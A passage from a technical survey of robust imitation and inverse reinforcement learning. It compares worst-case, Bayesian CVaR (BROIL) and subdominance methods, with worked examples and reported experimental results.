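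The exact method takes polynomial time, but it runs one ellipsoid search inside another, and Huang and colleagues expect it to be slow. Their practical alternative is follow the perturbed leader. In each round, the learner adds up all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, adds random noise, and plans for the total. The adversary adds up the learner's past feature expectations, also with noise, and picks the reward in W that gives this sum the lowest score. The learner ends with an equal mixture of its policies from all rounds.

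After T rounds, the mixture's worst-case return falls short of the best possible by at most

```
k² (6 + 4√(ln 1/ξ)) / √T        with probability at least 1 − 2ξ
```

In a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, the method appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on a desktop computer. For that many rounds, at 95 percent confidence, the formula only guarantees a shortfall of at most about 470. The proof bounds the sum of the feature totals by k, which is 25 here, so no return could exceed 25 anyway. The theorem therefore shows that the method eventually converges, but the evidence that a few hundred rounds are enough is only experimental.

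Without the noise, this becomes fictitious play, in which each side replies to the other's average past behaviour. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) uses it to choose between treatments using trial data. After 2,000 rounds, the worst-case regret was within 0.00009 of the minimum in every reported case. The bound for a multiplicative-weights algorithm on a problem of this size is 3.4 billion rounds. That bound is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm may need fewer rounds in practice, but its distance from the observed result suggests that round counts from theorems are a poor way to choose between algorithms.

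Huang and colleagues' gridworld policy was an average over the last 2,500 of 5,000 rounds, and it completely avoided the unfamiliar terrain. They also tried a version in which the learner moved in a random direction 10 percent of the time. The learner then kept further away from the unfamiliar terrain. It still slipped onto it sometimes, but much less often than the comparison policy did.

For the continuous cartpole task, Huang and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error and may not find the best policy. Approximate planning complicates the game because the test for plausible rewards depends on the planner. The test can accept two rewards and reject the one halfway between them, so the accepted rewards may not form a convex set. They prove that perturbed leader still works if the planner can reach any desired accuracy. Q-learning doesn't guarantee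 this, so the cartpole result is a practical demonstration that the proof doesn't cover.

### Small steps instead of full plans

All these iterative methods solve a complete planning problem in every round. Kamoutsi and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm instead takes small steps, adjusting provisional visit counts, provisional state values, and the weights all at once. If the visit counts have the learner leaving a state more often than it arrives, which no real policy could do, the algorithm changes that state's value until the imbalance is no longer advantageous. Each step needs only a few calls to a simulator.

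With very many states, even storing the visit counts is impractical, so Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict the counts to mixtures of a few given sets and build the state values from a few given functions. The required number of steps then depends on the number of these sets and functions, not on the number of states. For ten features, γ = 0.9 and 95 percent confidence, their bound requires about 595 demonstrations of 19 steps to reach the same error of 3 as in the calculation above.

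An approximation error adds to this one. It depends on whether the building blocks can represent a good policy, so more demonstrations or steps don't remove it. If the household robot's only blocks were the visit counts of the demonstrator and of policy A, its safest mixture would copy the demonstrator and miss the gain of 5/7, which requires policy B. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest taking the blocks from simple hand-written policies or from several cheap demonstrators. They tested the algorithm only in preliminary experiments on a small task.

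### Imitation as a game over symmetric rewards

Several imitation methods solve a similar game with a broader set of rewards. Moment matching takes a class of functions of states and actions and minimises the largest difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's average values for any function in the class. Feature matching is the special case where the functions are weighted sums of features.

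Kamoutsi and colleagues define the "distance" between learner and demonstrator as the largest amount by which the learner does worse than the demonstrator under any cost function in the class. With Syed and Schapire's nonnegative weights, this distance can be negative, and its lowest possible value is −v*. If the class contains the negative of each of its members, the lowest value is zero, just as negated copies of the features forced v* to zero. Copying the demonstrator is then an optimal solution. It is the only one if, in addition, any difference in visit counts changes the total cost under some function in the class.

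Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a neural network called a discriminator as the adversary. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the learner gets more reward for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. Suppose a pair makes up 30 percent of the demonstrator's visits and 10 percent of the learner's. A perfect discriminator then gives it a 75 percent chance of coming from the demonstrator, which encourages the learner to visit it more. Once the visit frequencies match everywhere, every pair gets 50 percent, so the reward is constant and the learner can't increase it by changing its behavior.

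Maximum-entropy methods add the randomness (entropy) of the policy to the learner's payoff:

```
max over π  min over w  of  [ entropy(π) + w·(mu(π) − mu_E) ]
```

The weights here are unbounded, so if any feature is mismatched, the adversary can lower the payoff without limit. The learner must therefore match every feature exactly, and the entropy term then selects the most random of the matching policies. This breaks ties, but it does not favor policies that might do better than the demonstrator.

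GAIL also subtracts a penalty, or regulariser, from the adversary's objective, and its size depends on the reward the adversary chooses. This is especially important with limited demonstrations, because an unrestricted adversary could penalise the learner for not reproducing every accident in the data. The penalty determines which mismatches lower the learner's score most, so it affects the result whenever the learner can't match the demonstrations exactly. Leaving aside a small entropy bonus that GAIL may also include, the penalty doesn't change the ideal solution. It is lowest for a constant reward, under which all policies tie, so the adversary can always keep a policy from scoring higher than exact copying.

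A penalty centred on an informative guess has a different effect. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the adversary choose almost any cost function but charge it α times the squared distance from a prior guess. We can see what this does by applying it to feature weights, with ŵ as the guess and d as the learner's margins, mu(π) − mu_E. If no other limits bind, the adversary's best choice is w = ŵ − d/(2α). Substituting this into the payoff gives

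```
min over w of [ w·d + α‖w − ŵ‖² ]  =  ŵ·d − ‖d‖²/(4α)
```

So the learner maximises its gain under the guess, minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrator. If the guess is zero, only the penalty remains and the learner copies. For the household robot with a guess of (0.5, 0.5), the solution moves as α grows:

| α | Policy | Watering margin | Papers margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copy the demonstrator | 0 | 0 |
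| 0.5 | A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3, otherwise copy | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5/7 | A with probability 4/7, otherwise B | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 5 | A with probability 0.4, otherwise B | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 15 or more | B | −1 | +3 |

The learner ignores the guess when α is zero, and as α becomes very large it comes to trust the guess completely and loses its protection. In between, it can beat the demonstrator without firm assumptions about signs, but it does worse than the demonstrator if the guess has both signs wrong. Junca and Leiva describe α as weighing prior information against the demonstrations, but the designer can't use the demonstrations to determine how large α should be. The penalty also makes the game harder to solve. Their bound on the number of steps contains a term that grows with α² and with the cube of the number of states, and this term disappears when α is zero.

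Their game is convex for one player and concave for the other, which makes a convergence guarantee possible. GAIL's game generally lacks this structure when both players are neural networks. Kamoutsi and colleagues noted in 2021 that it was unclear whether alternating updates converge outside special linear cases, and Junca and Leiva still describe the theory as limited. GAIL nevertheless performs well on difficult benchmarks.

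### What goes wrong in practice

A reported gain may be entirely sampling error. Suppose the household demonstrator already follows the worst-case mixture, with true feature expectations of (4.71, 3.71), so that v* = 0. If the recorded runs average (4, 3), the solver returns that mixture and reports a gain of 0.71, which is harmless because the policy is the demonstrator's own. If the recorded runs instead average (3.71, 3.71), the solver follows A with probability 3/7 and reports a gain of 0.57, but the robot waters 0.43 less than the demonstrator.

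With 100 demonstrations, ten features and γ = 0.9, Syed and Schapire's formula allows an error of about 3.5 in each feature total. The real error depends on how much the runs vary and is often smaller. A designer can estimate it by setting some demonstrations aside and recalculating the margins against them, and can then treat any gain within that variation as zero.

The solver may also stop before it has solved the game. After one round of the example above, the learner's only policy is B, which loses 1 if only watering matters. Plotting the payoff in each round doesn't reveal this, because the learner always does well against weights it has just planned for, but bounds on v* do. The mixture's smallest feature margin is a lower bound, and the best margin any policy achieves under the average of the weights so far is an upper bound. After two rounds these are 0.5 and 0.81. Junca and Leiva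 judge their solutions by a gap of this kind. If the lower bound is still negative when time runs out, copying the demonstrator is safer than using the mixture.

The upper bound requires an exact planner, so this check isn't available with neural networks. If a GAIL discriminator gives every state-action pair a probability of 50 percent, the learner may match the demonstrator, or the discriminator may be too weak to find the difference.

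Exact feature matching can also produce behaviour that is more random than the demonstrator's. Suppose a road has three lanes, the only feature is the lane number, and the demonstrator always drives in lane 2. The learner has to match an average of 2, and the most random way to do so is to spend a third of the time in each lane. Giving each lane its own feature fixes this, because the learner must then match the time spent in each lane.

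## Measuring the cost of caution and trading it against expected return

A solver can find a worst-case policy without knowing how likely each reward is. This is useful because demonstrations rarely determine those probabilities, but without the probabilities we can't calculate how much expected return the caution gives up. In the two-route problem, a learner that maximises its worst-case return takes the bottom route, which earns 90 under either reward, instead of the top route, which earns 100 under reward 1 and 70 under reward 2. We can't judge from the reward set alone whether this is a good trade.

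The cost of conservatism is the expected return that a learner gives up by choosing a cautious policy instead of the one with the highest expected return. Suppose that reward 1 has probability 0.8 and reward 2 has probability 0.2. The top route then earns 94 on average and the bottom route earns 90, so choosing the bottom route gives up 4 in expected return and raises the worst case by 20, from 70 to 90. The policy that minimises worst-case regret, which takes the bottom route two times in three, gives up about 2.7 and raises the worst case by 13.3.

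These figures depend heavily on the probabilities. If reward 2 has probability q, taking the bottom route lowers the expected return by 10 − 30q, which falls to zero at q = 1/3. Above that point, the bottom route is better on average as well as in the worst case, so the cautious learner gives up no expected return.

The calculation also requires the rewards to be on a common scale. Doubling reward 2 doesn't change which route scores higher under it, but both routes then average 108 and the cost of conservatism drops from 4 to 0.

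### Probabilities from demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, supplies the probabilities. The designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before seeing any demonstrations. The demonstrations then raise the probability of rewards that explain them well:

```
P(w given demonstrations)  ∝  P(w) × Π exp(c·Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s,b))
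```

The product is over the recorded state-action pairs. Q(s,a) is calculated under w as in the Boltzmann-rational model, with c = 1/β. A large c corresponds to a nearly perfect demonstrator, and c = 0 corresponds to one who acts at random.

The resulting distribution, the posterior, usually has no convenient formula, so a program draws samples from it. The program proposes a small change to the current weights, solves the planning problem for the new weights to see how well they explain the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. It outputs a list of N plausible rewards, each with probability 1/N.

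A single run of a planner is then enough to find the policy with the highest expected return. Returns are linear in the weights, so a policy's average return over the list equals its return under the average weights. But the policy the planner finds may do very badly under some of the sampled rewards.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has two standard measures of risk that are less extreme than the worst case. Both use a level α, such as 0.95. The value at risk (VaR) of a policy is the highest return that it reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is its average return in the worst 1 − α of cases. Each case here is a possible reward function, and the return under it is already averaged over runs, so neither measure captures the risk that a single run goes badly by chance.

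The top route earns 70 under reward 2, which has probability 0.2, and 100 otherwise. The worst 10 percent of cases therefore all earn 70, so the CVaR at that level is 70. Half of the worst 40 percent earn 70 and the other half earn 100, so the CVaR at that level is 85. The VaR at the 40 percent level is 100, because the route earns 100 with probability 0.8, which is more than the required 0.6.

VaR does not depend on how bad the cases beyond its cut-off are. If the top route's return under reward 2 fell from 70 to −1,000, the VaR at that level would still be 100, while the CVaR would fall to −450. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, whereas standard solvers handle the CVaR problem well.

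CVaR can be described using the game from the earlier sections, with an adversary that may shift probability between rewards but can't raise any reward's probability to more than 1/(1 − α) times its original value. The adversary does the most harm by moving as much probability as it can onto the rewards where the policy does worst, and the policy's average return is then its CVaR. For the worst 40 percent, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to 2.5, so it can raise the probability of reward 2 from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives the top route a CVaR of 85.

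Maximising CVaR is therefore a worst-case problem over a smaller set of rewards, namely the averages that the adversary can still reach. By the suboptimality formula, a learner that maximises the CVaR of its margin can beat the demonstrator exactly when the demonstrator is suboptimal under all of those averages. The learner can still gain when the demonstrator is optimal under some reward in W, as long as that reward is improbable enough.

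### High-confidence bounds on policy loss

A designer can use VaR to check a policy before trying to improve it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound a policy's loss, which is its regret under the demonstrator's true reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the sizes of the weights add up to 1.
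2. Calculate the policy's regret under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the regret at position α in the list, moved up a little to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and 95 percent confidence, the method reports the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. The confidence level covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not the risk of a wrong prior or a wrong value of c.

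Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. For each grid they drew true weights at random, generated perfect demonstrations, and bounded the loss of a policy from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. The bound at α = 0.95 exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98 percent of the grids. A bound derived from Syed and Schapire's theorem was 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine, and it would take 23,146 demonstrations to reduce it to 0.94.

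That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights scaled this way, no policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so a bound of 47.53 is uninformative. A fairer comparison is with a worst-case bound that Brown and Niekum derive themselves, which is the largest difference between the policy and the demonstrator on any single feature total. Across a range of policies, their VaR bound was often four times tighter than this worst-case bound.

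A driving test shows what the looser bound can do to a decision. The demonstrator changed lanes at random for 100 steps while avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Brown and Niekum then bounded the loss of three policies from this single demonstration and averaged the results over 20 repetitions:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
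| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. Cars are in some lane at every step but collide only occasionally, so the largest difference in feature totals comes from the safe driver's preference for the right lane. The adversary puts all the weight on that difference, although the demonstration gives no evidence that lanes matter so much. The VaR bound gives little weight to such a reward and ranks the three policies correctly.

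Brown and Niekum's companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), describes how a hospital robot that lifts patients could use the same bound. The robot would check its factory policy against a nurse's demonstrations, look for a policy with a lower bound if the first one failed, and ask for more demonstrations if that failed too. The search changes the action in one state at a time and keeps whichever change lowers the bound most. On a small grid where the demonstration showed only that red squares were worse than white ones, the search produced a policy that avoided red, whereas the policy for the most likely reward was based on red being only slightly worse.

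### The BROIL objective

This search can get stuck, since it stops as soon as no single change helps. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace VaR with CVaR and solve for the best policy directly. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted average:

```
λ · (mean performance)  +  (1 − λ) · (CVaR of performance)
```

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the learner optimizes only the expected return, and with λ = 0 it optimizes only the tail. Performance under a sampled reward wᵢ, written ψᵢ, can be measured absolutely, as wᵢ·mu(π), or relative to the demonstrator, as the margin wᵢ·(mu(π) − mu_E).

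BROIL extends the linear program for apprenticeship learning described earlier, in which the variables x(s,a) count discounted visits:

```
maximise  λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α) ]
such that zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ  and  zᵢ ≥ 0      for every sampled reward i
          x satisfies the same visit-count constraints as before
```

Here pᵢ is the probability of reward i, σ is a threshold that the solver chooses, and zᵢ is how far performance under reward i falls below that threshold. The bracket equals the CVaR when σ maximizes it. For the top route and a tail of 10 percent, σ = 70 gives no shortfall, so the bracket is 70. Raising σ to 100 would give a shortfall of 30 with probability 0.2 and reduce the bracket to 100 − 6/0.1 = 40, so the solver keeps σ at 70.

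In the absolute form, the top route has a mean of 94 and a CVaR of 70, so it scores 70 + 24λ, where λ is the weight on the mean. The bottom route scores 90 for every λ, so the two are equal at λ = 5/6. The learner takes the bottom route below that value and the top route above it, and no mixture of the two scores higher than both. At λ = 5/6, the bottom route's expected loss of 4 relative to the top route balances its tail gain of 20, since 4 × 5/6 = 20 × 1/6.

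The size of the tail also matters. If the designer counts the worst 60 percent of cases instead of the worst 10 percent, the top route's CVaR rises to 90. The top route then ties with the bottom route even at λ = 0.

In the margin form, the bottom route has a mean of −4 and a CVaR of −10 relative to a demonstrator on the top route, so the learner copies the demonstrator whatever λ is. In the two-driver example, if the two rewards are equally likely, the bold policy has a mean margin of 0.1 and a CVaR of −0.8, and the learner switches to bold driving once λ exceeds 8/9. More caution therefore keeps the learner close to the demonstrator here, whereas in the absolute form it moves the learner away.

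Changing λ can't make up for missing evidence. If the posterior contains only rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal, the learner can't improve on the demonstrator in the same environment. If the posterior is symmetric, with w and −w always equally likely, every policy has a mean margin of zero, and any mismatch in features that might matter lowers the CVaR. So for any λ below 1, the learner matches the demonstrator, as in the game over the unit ball.

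### Two small experiments

Brown and colleagues first apply BROIL without a demonstrator. A factory machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement is expensive. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the cost's distribution has a tail that gets longer as the machine ages. They sample 2,000 rewards from these distributions and set α to 0.99, so the CVaR is the average of the worst 20 samples.

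With λ = 1, the best policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes does so in the second and third. Values in between give a range of policies, and Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little expected return makes the tail much better. The expected return lost to caution can be measured here because the designer supplied the distribution. Because the tail is heavy and contains only 20 samples, a new draw of rewards might change the figures noticeably.

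Their other experiment uses one ambiguous demonstration on a small grid of red and white squares. The demonstrator walks through white squares to an exit in the bottom right corner, which suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good. The demonstration doesn't show what to do from the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red squares. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set α to 0.95.

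A learner that planned for the mean reward took the shortcut. With λ = 0, the margin form avoided red completely, while the absolute form crossed a single red square on the far right. The two forms differ because the tail of absolute returns is dominated by rewards under which white squares also carry a high penalty, and the best way to limit that penalty is to leave quickly. These rewards matter less in the margin form because the demonstrator also incurs the penalty for white squares. The margin form's worst cases are rewards under which red carries a very high penalty, since the demonstrator never stepped on red.

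Brown and colleagues compared these policies with two baselines. The worst-case baseline avoided red squares but moved so randomly that it didn't always leave quickly. The maximum-entropy baseline also moved randomly, sometimes crossing red squares and sometimes walking away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL did better than either baseline.

The worst-case baseline was a weakened version of the linear program of Syed and colleagues. The experiment didn't assume that anyone knew whether red or white was good, so Brown and colleagues let the weights take either sign. As a result, the learner could do no better than match the demonstrator's feature totals. A worst-case learner that used the demonstration to narrow W, as Huang and colleagues do, might have behaved much more sensibly.

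The evaluation also favours BROIL, because Brown and colleagues scored every policy under the same posterior that BROIL uses for optimisation. By construction, no policy can have a higher mean than BROIL with λ = 1, or a higher CVaR than BROIL with λ = 0 when both use the same form of performance. The experiments confirm that λ works as intended, but they don't test whether the posterior gives realistic probabilities to the rewards people actually have.

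Both problems are tiny, but the linear program can handle larger ones. Solving it took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states, given a list of sampled rewards. Producing that list is often the harder part, because the sampler has to solve a planning problem for each proposed reward.

### Continuous tasks and learned posteriors

The linear program needs known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by improving a neural-network policy in small steps. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, scores the runs under every sampled reward, finds the threshold σ, and adjusts the policy to raise the BROIL objective. Rewards in the tail count for more in this adjustment. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, a reward in the tail has 21 times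 the influence of an equally likely reward outside it. Scoring the same runs under many rewards takes extra computation but no extra runs.

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past a grey area of uncertain terrain. Crossing the area was slightly beneficial on average but had a 5 percent chance of a very large penalty. The robot drove straight through when λ was high and took a longer route around when λ was low. But the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the CVaR. Training becomes unstable when it concentrates on a few bad rewards, so a designer who compares trained networks to measure the cost of caution may also be measuring the effects of failed training.

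Javed and colleagues also tested the method against true tasks, which the earlier experiments with BROIL didn't do. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up litter and keep out of a grey border. It learns from three pairs of human demonstrations, with a label for the better one in each pair. These are the averages over ten training runs:

| Method | Litter collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
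| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Planning for the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Planning for the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Policy-gradient BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Here the partly cautious learner collected over five times as much litter as the learner that planned for the mean reward. Under the mean reward, being in the white area was worth about as much as picking up litter, so the robot had little reason to work. Many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, and a policy that idled there would have done badly under them. Caution therefore stopped the robot from exploiting a feature that happened to correlate with good demonstrations. A cautious policy can't have a higher expected return under the posterior than the policy that plans for the mean, but it evidently can have a higher return under the true reward.

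In the video game Boxing, BROIL scored 23.9 on average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5, and no other method scored above 1.7. For both Boxing and TrashBot, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ they tried, which was 0.3 for Boxing and 0.8 for TrashBot. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ this way, and results with λ fixed in advance might be worse.

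### Averaging over the feasible rewards

BROIL's results depend on its prior, and even a prior meant to express ignorance can favour some behaviour over others. The usual such prior is uniform over the cube of rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this in the two-state environment mentioned earlier, where one of the four deterministic policies is optimal for only a sixth of the cube.

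In the first state, the agent can stay and earn x per step, or move to the second state. There, both actions keep it in place, one earning y per step and the other z. When the discount factor is close to 1, the reward for the single step between the states hardly matters, so the best long-run choice depends on which of x, y and z is largest. Each is largest in a third of the cube, so moving and collecting y is optimal in one third, and moving and collecting z in another. Staying is optimal in the remaining third, which is split between two policies, a sixth of the cube each, because a policy must also specify an action for the second state.

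Lazzati and Metelli regard this as hidden prior knowledge, and their bounds on values and shortfalls give each policy an equal share instead. An equal share isn't obviously more neutral, since a state with two chances of a good reward is arguably a better bet than a state with one. The equal shares also depend on the environment and may not hold in the one where the learner will work. Lazzati and Metelli present the prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real rewards follow it.

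What they gain is a simple answer. Minimising the average regret over the feasible rewards in their bounded set is equivalent to planning with the centroid, the average of those rewards. They derive formulas for it, so no sampling is necessary. For an optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy, after rescaling, the centroid is:

- 1 for the demonstrated action in a state the demonstrator visited
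- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions

The state values in the formula for feasible rewards are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero. This leaves only each action's shortfall, which is zero for the demonstrated action. The 1/A comes from unvisited states, where each action is equally likely to be the best. For the two noisy models, when the demonstrator can reach every state, the reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking the action. The Boltzmann-rational model measures this probability relative to that of the most likely action.

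Estimating the centroid takes little data. If an optimal demonstrator reaches ten states and each run has at least a 0.1 probability of visiting any given one of them, then 53 sufficiently long runs are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 percent confidence. If the model of behaviour is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal for the demonstrator's true reward.

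The results are harder to defend in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner's arrow actions moved it in the opposite direction from the demonstrator's. In the states the demonstrator had visited, the learner tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions, although they now led somewhere else. The centroid rewards the action itself because averaging removes any information about which destinations are valuable. Lazzati and Metelli did not score these policies against a true reward, so the simulations only illustrate the behaviour.

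Planning with the centroid also adds no caution, because planning with an average reward is BROIL with λ = 1, whatever the prior. With four actions, the learner earns 0.25 per step in a state that the demonstrator never entered, but nothing for an undemonstrated action in a familiar state. If an obstacle blocks the demonstrated route, the learner may therefore drive into the ditch that the demonstrator drove past rather than make an unusual manoeuvre on the road.

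### When the probabilities are wrong

Defenders of the worst case can reply that a prior matters most where the demonstrations contain no information, which is also where an unfamiliar hazard would be. In Javed and colleagues' experiment, for example, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and none of the demonstrations entered a certain region of the table. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to 1, as they should, but their mean was positive, which no demonstration supported. The learner that planned for the mean therefore spent an average of 13.5 steps per episode in the region, compared with 1.7 for BROIL with λ = 0.15.

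CVaR gives some protection against this kind of error, but it relies on the same samples. If a catastrophic reward has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 2,000 independent samples will miss it about 82 percent of the time, and changing α or λ can't correct for the omission. More samples won't help if the designer's prior excludes that reward.

Overconfidence in the demonstrator causes a similar problem. When Brown and Niekum's simulated demonstrators took a random action 20 percent of the time, bounds with c between 1 and 10 were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With c = 50, the method treated the random actions as deliberate and often underestimated the policy's true loss. Their main test also drew the true weights from the same kind of distribution as the prior, a match that a designer can't count on with people.

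A wrong probability can reverse the sign of the cost of conservatism. If a designer gives reward 2 a probability of 0.2 when 0.5 would be right, the calculation shows the bottom route earning 4 less on average than the top route, when it actually earns 5 more.

This argument is strong against using the mean alone, but it doesn't show that the pure worst case is safer. Choosing a reward set also requires a judgement about which rewards are plausible, and a designer can leave the true reward out of W as easily as out of a prior. A set that is too broad can also be dangerous. In Brown and Niekum's driving test, the worst-case bound ranked a driver that tried to hit cars above one that never did, because it gave an absurd reward as much weight as a sensible one.

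A designer who distrusts the probabilities can limit their influence, for example by setting a floor for the worst case over W and maximising the expected return among the policies that meet it. The floor applies to the return averaged over the learner's random choices. If it is 80 in the two-route problem, the learner takes the bottom route half the time, and its expected return is 92, which is 2 less than it would be without the floor. Each extra point of guaranteed return lowers the expected return by 0.2. If the probabilities are wrong, the learner loses some expected return, but the floor still holds for every reward in W.

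The designer may not need precise probabilities to choose between the two routes by expected return. With the original scales, the bottom route is better on average whenever reward 2 has a probability above 1/3, so the designer only has to judge whether that probability is above or below 1/3.

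## Information that lets a learner beat its demonstrator

A floor on the worst case limits what a learner can lose but doesn't guarantee a gain. To guarantee one (v* > 0), extra information has to exclude every reward, and every blend of rewards, under which the demonstrator is optimal. Known signs sometimes do this. A second demonstrator, a ranking or the answer to a question can also do it, but each relies on an assumption that may be false.

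### Beating each demonstration instead of the average

Syed and Schapire compare the learner with the demonstrator's average feature totals, but a learner can beat the average and still do worse than some of the demonstrations. Suppose a person lands a simulated spacecraft twice, and the two features are distance from the pad and spin, with lower values better. The first landing's totals are (2, 6) and the second's are (6, 2), so the average is (4, 4). A learner whose landings total (3, 3) beats the average by 1 on both features. But the first landing was better than the learner's if the person cares only about distance, and the second was better if they care only about spin.

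Subdominance, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how far a run is from beating a single demonstration on every cost by a chosen margin. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, write it as

```
subdom(run, demo) = Σₖ max( 0,  αₖ·(fₖ(run) − fₖ(demo)) + 1 )
```

Here fₖ is the total of cost k, and 1/αₖ is the required margin. With both values of α set to 1, the learner's landing scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 on distance against the first demonstration and 3 − 6 + 1 = −2 on spin, which counts as 0, so its subdominance is 2. Its subdominance against the second demonstration is also 2. A landing with costs (1, 1) has a subdominance of 0 against both.

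Because negative terms count as 0, a demonstration stops affecting the learner once the learner beats it by the margin. Suppose the person also makes a terrible landing, with costs of (9, 9). This raises the average to about (5.7, 5.7), which is easier to beat. The learner's subdominance against the terrible landing is already 0, so adding it doesn't make the learner imitate it.

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) train neural-network policies to minimise subdominance. Their method, MinSubFI, relies on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, that people facing hard decisions settle for acceptable results. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal. A demonstrator's thresholds for what is acceptable may change between runs, for example with practice or fatigue.

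Their acceptability theorem says that a run with zero subdominance against a demonstration is lower than the demonstration on every cost, and therefore on every weighted sum of the costs with nonnegative weights. If the demonstration met the person's thresholds, the run does too. When the weights sum to 1, the run's worst-case margin over that demonstration is at least the smallest 1/αₖ.

Often no policy can reach zero, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the demonstrations that the learner fails to beat. A further result is that if the learner fails to beat 20 of 100 independent demonstrations by the margin on at least one cost, its runs are acceptable for at least 80 percent of new demonstrations on average. This holds only if the achievable cost totals form a convex set and training finds the best solution, which isn't guaranteed with neural networks.

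Shah and colleagues tested MinSubFI on five simulated control tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task from a suboptimal policy, and on lunar landings by non-experts. The table gives true returns, averaged over three training runs for the learners. T-REX, a ranking method described below, used the same cost features as MinSubFI.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | MinSubFI |
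|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 200 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 256 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 891 | 4,293 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | −254 | −310 | 193 |

These figures are for the version of MinSubFI that trains in the simulator and compares whole runs. It beat the average demonstration every time, but it beat the best demonstration only on Cartpole and HalfCheetah. With human demonstrations its lead was small, and the other four versions scored between −487 and 6.

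Shah and colleagues also measured how often each learner's runs beat a demonstration on every cost, relative to how often one demonstration beats another. MinSubFI's ratio was between 1.03 and 2.64 on the five tasks with synthetic demonstrations, while the version of T-REX in the table scored 0.00 on all of them. The ratio does not show how often the learner succeeds. If one demonstration in ten beats another, a ratio of 2 means the learner succeeds one time in five.

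A high ratio doesn't ensure a high return. On the lunar lander, a version of MinSubFI that learned its own cost features from labelled demonstrations had the highest ratio of any method, 2.24, but an average return of −269. Beating the demonstrations on the listed costs evidently isn't enough when those costs omit part of what the task rewards.

Shah and colleagues show that minimising subdominance can favour failure over a slow success. In their example, every state except the successful end state costs 10. A demonstration takes four steps and costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a run that fails after three states costs only 30. They fix this by adding costs to runs that end too soon, which requires the designer to know roughly how long the task should take. If a designer gets the sign of a feature wrong, the learner tries to do worse than every demonstration on that feature.

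### Several imperfect demonstrators

A second demonstrator can make up for not knowing the sign of a weight. Suppose the absolute values of the two weights sum to 1, and the household robot again doesn't know whether its owner likes having papers cleared, so v* = 0. A second person follows policy B, which has feature expectations (3, 6), compared with the first demonstrator's (4, 3). The robot knows that this second person is within 0.5 of optimal.

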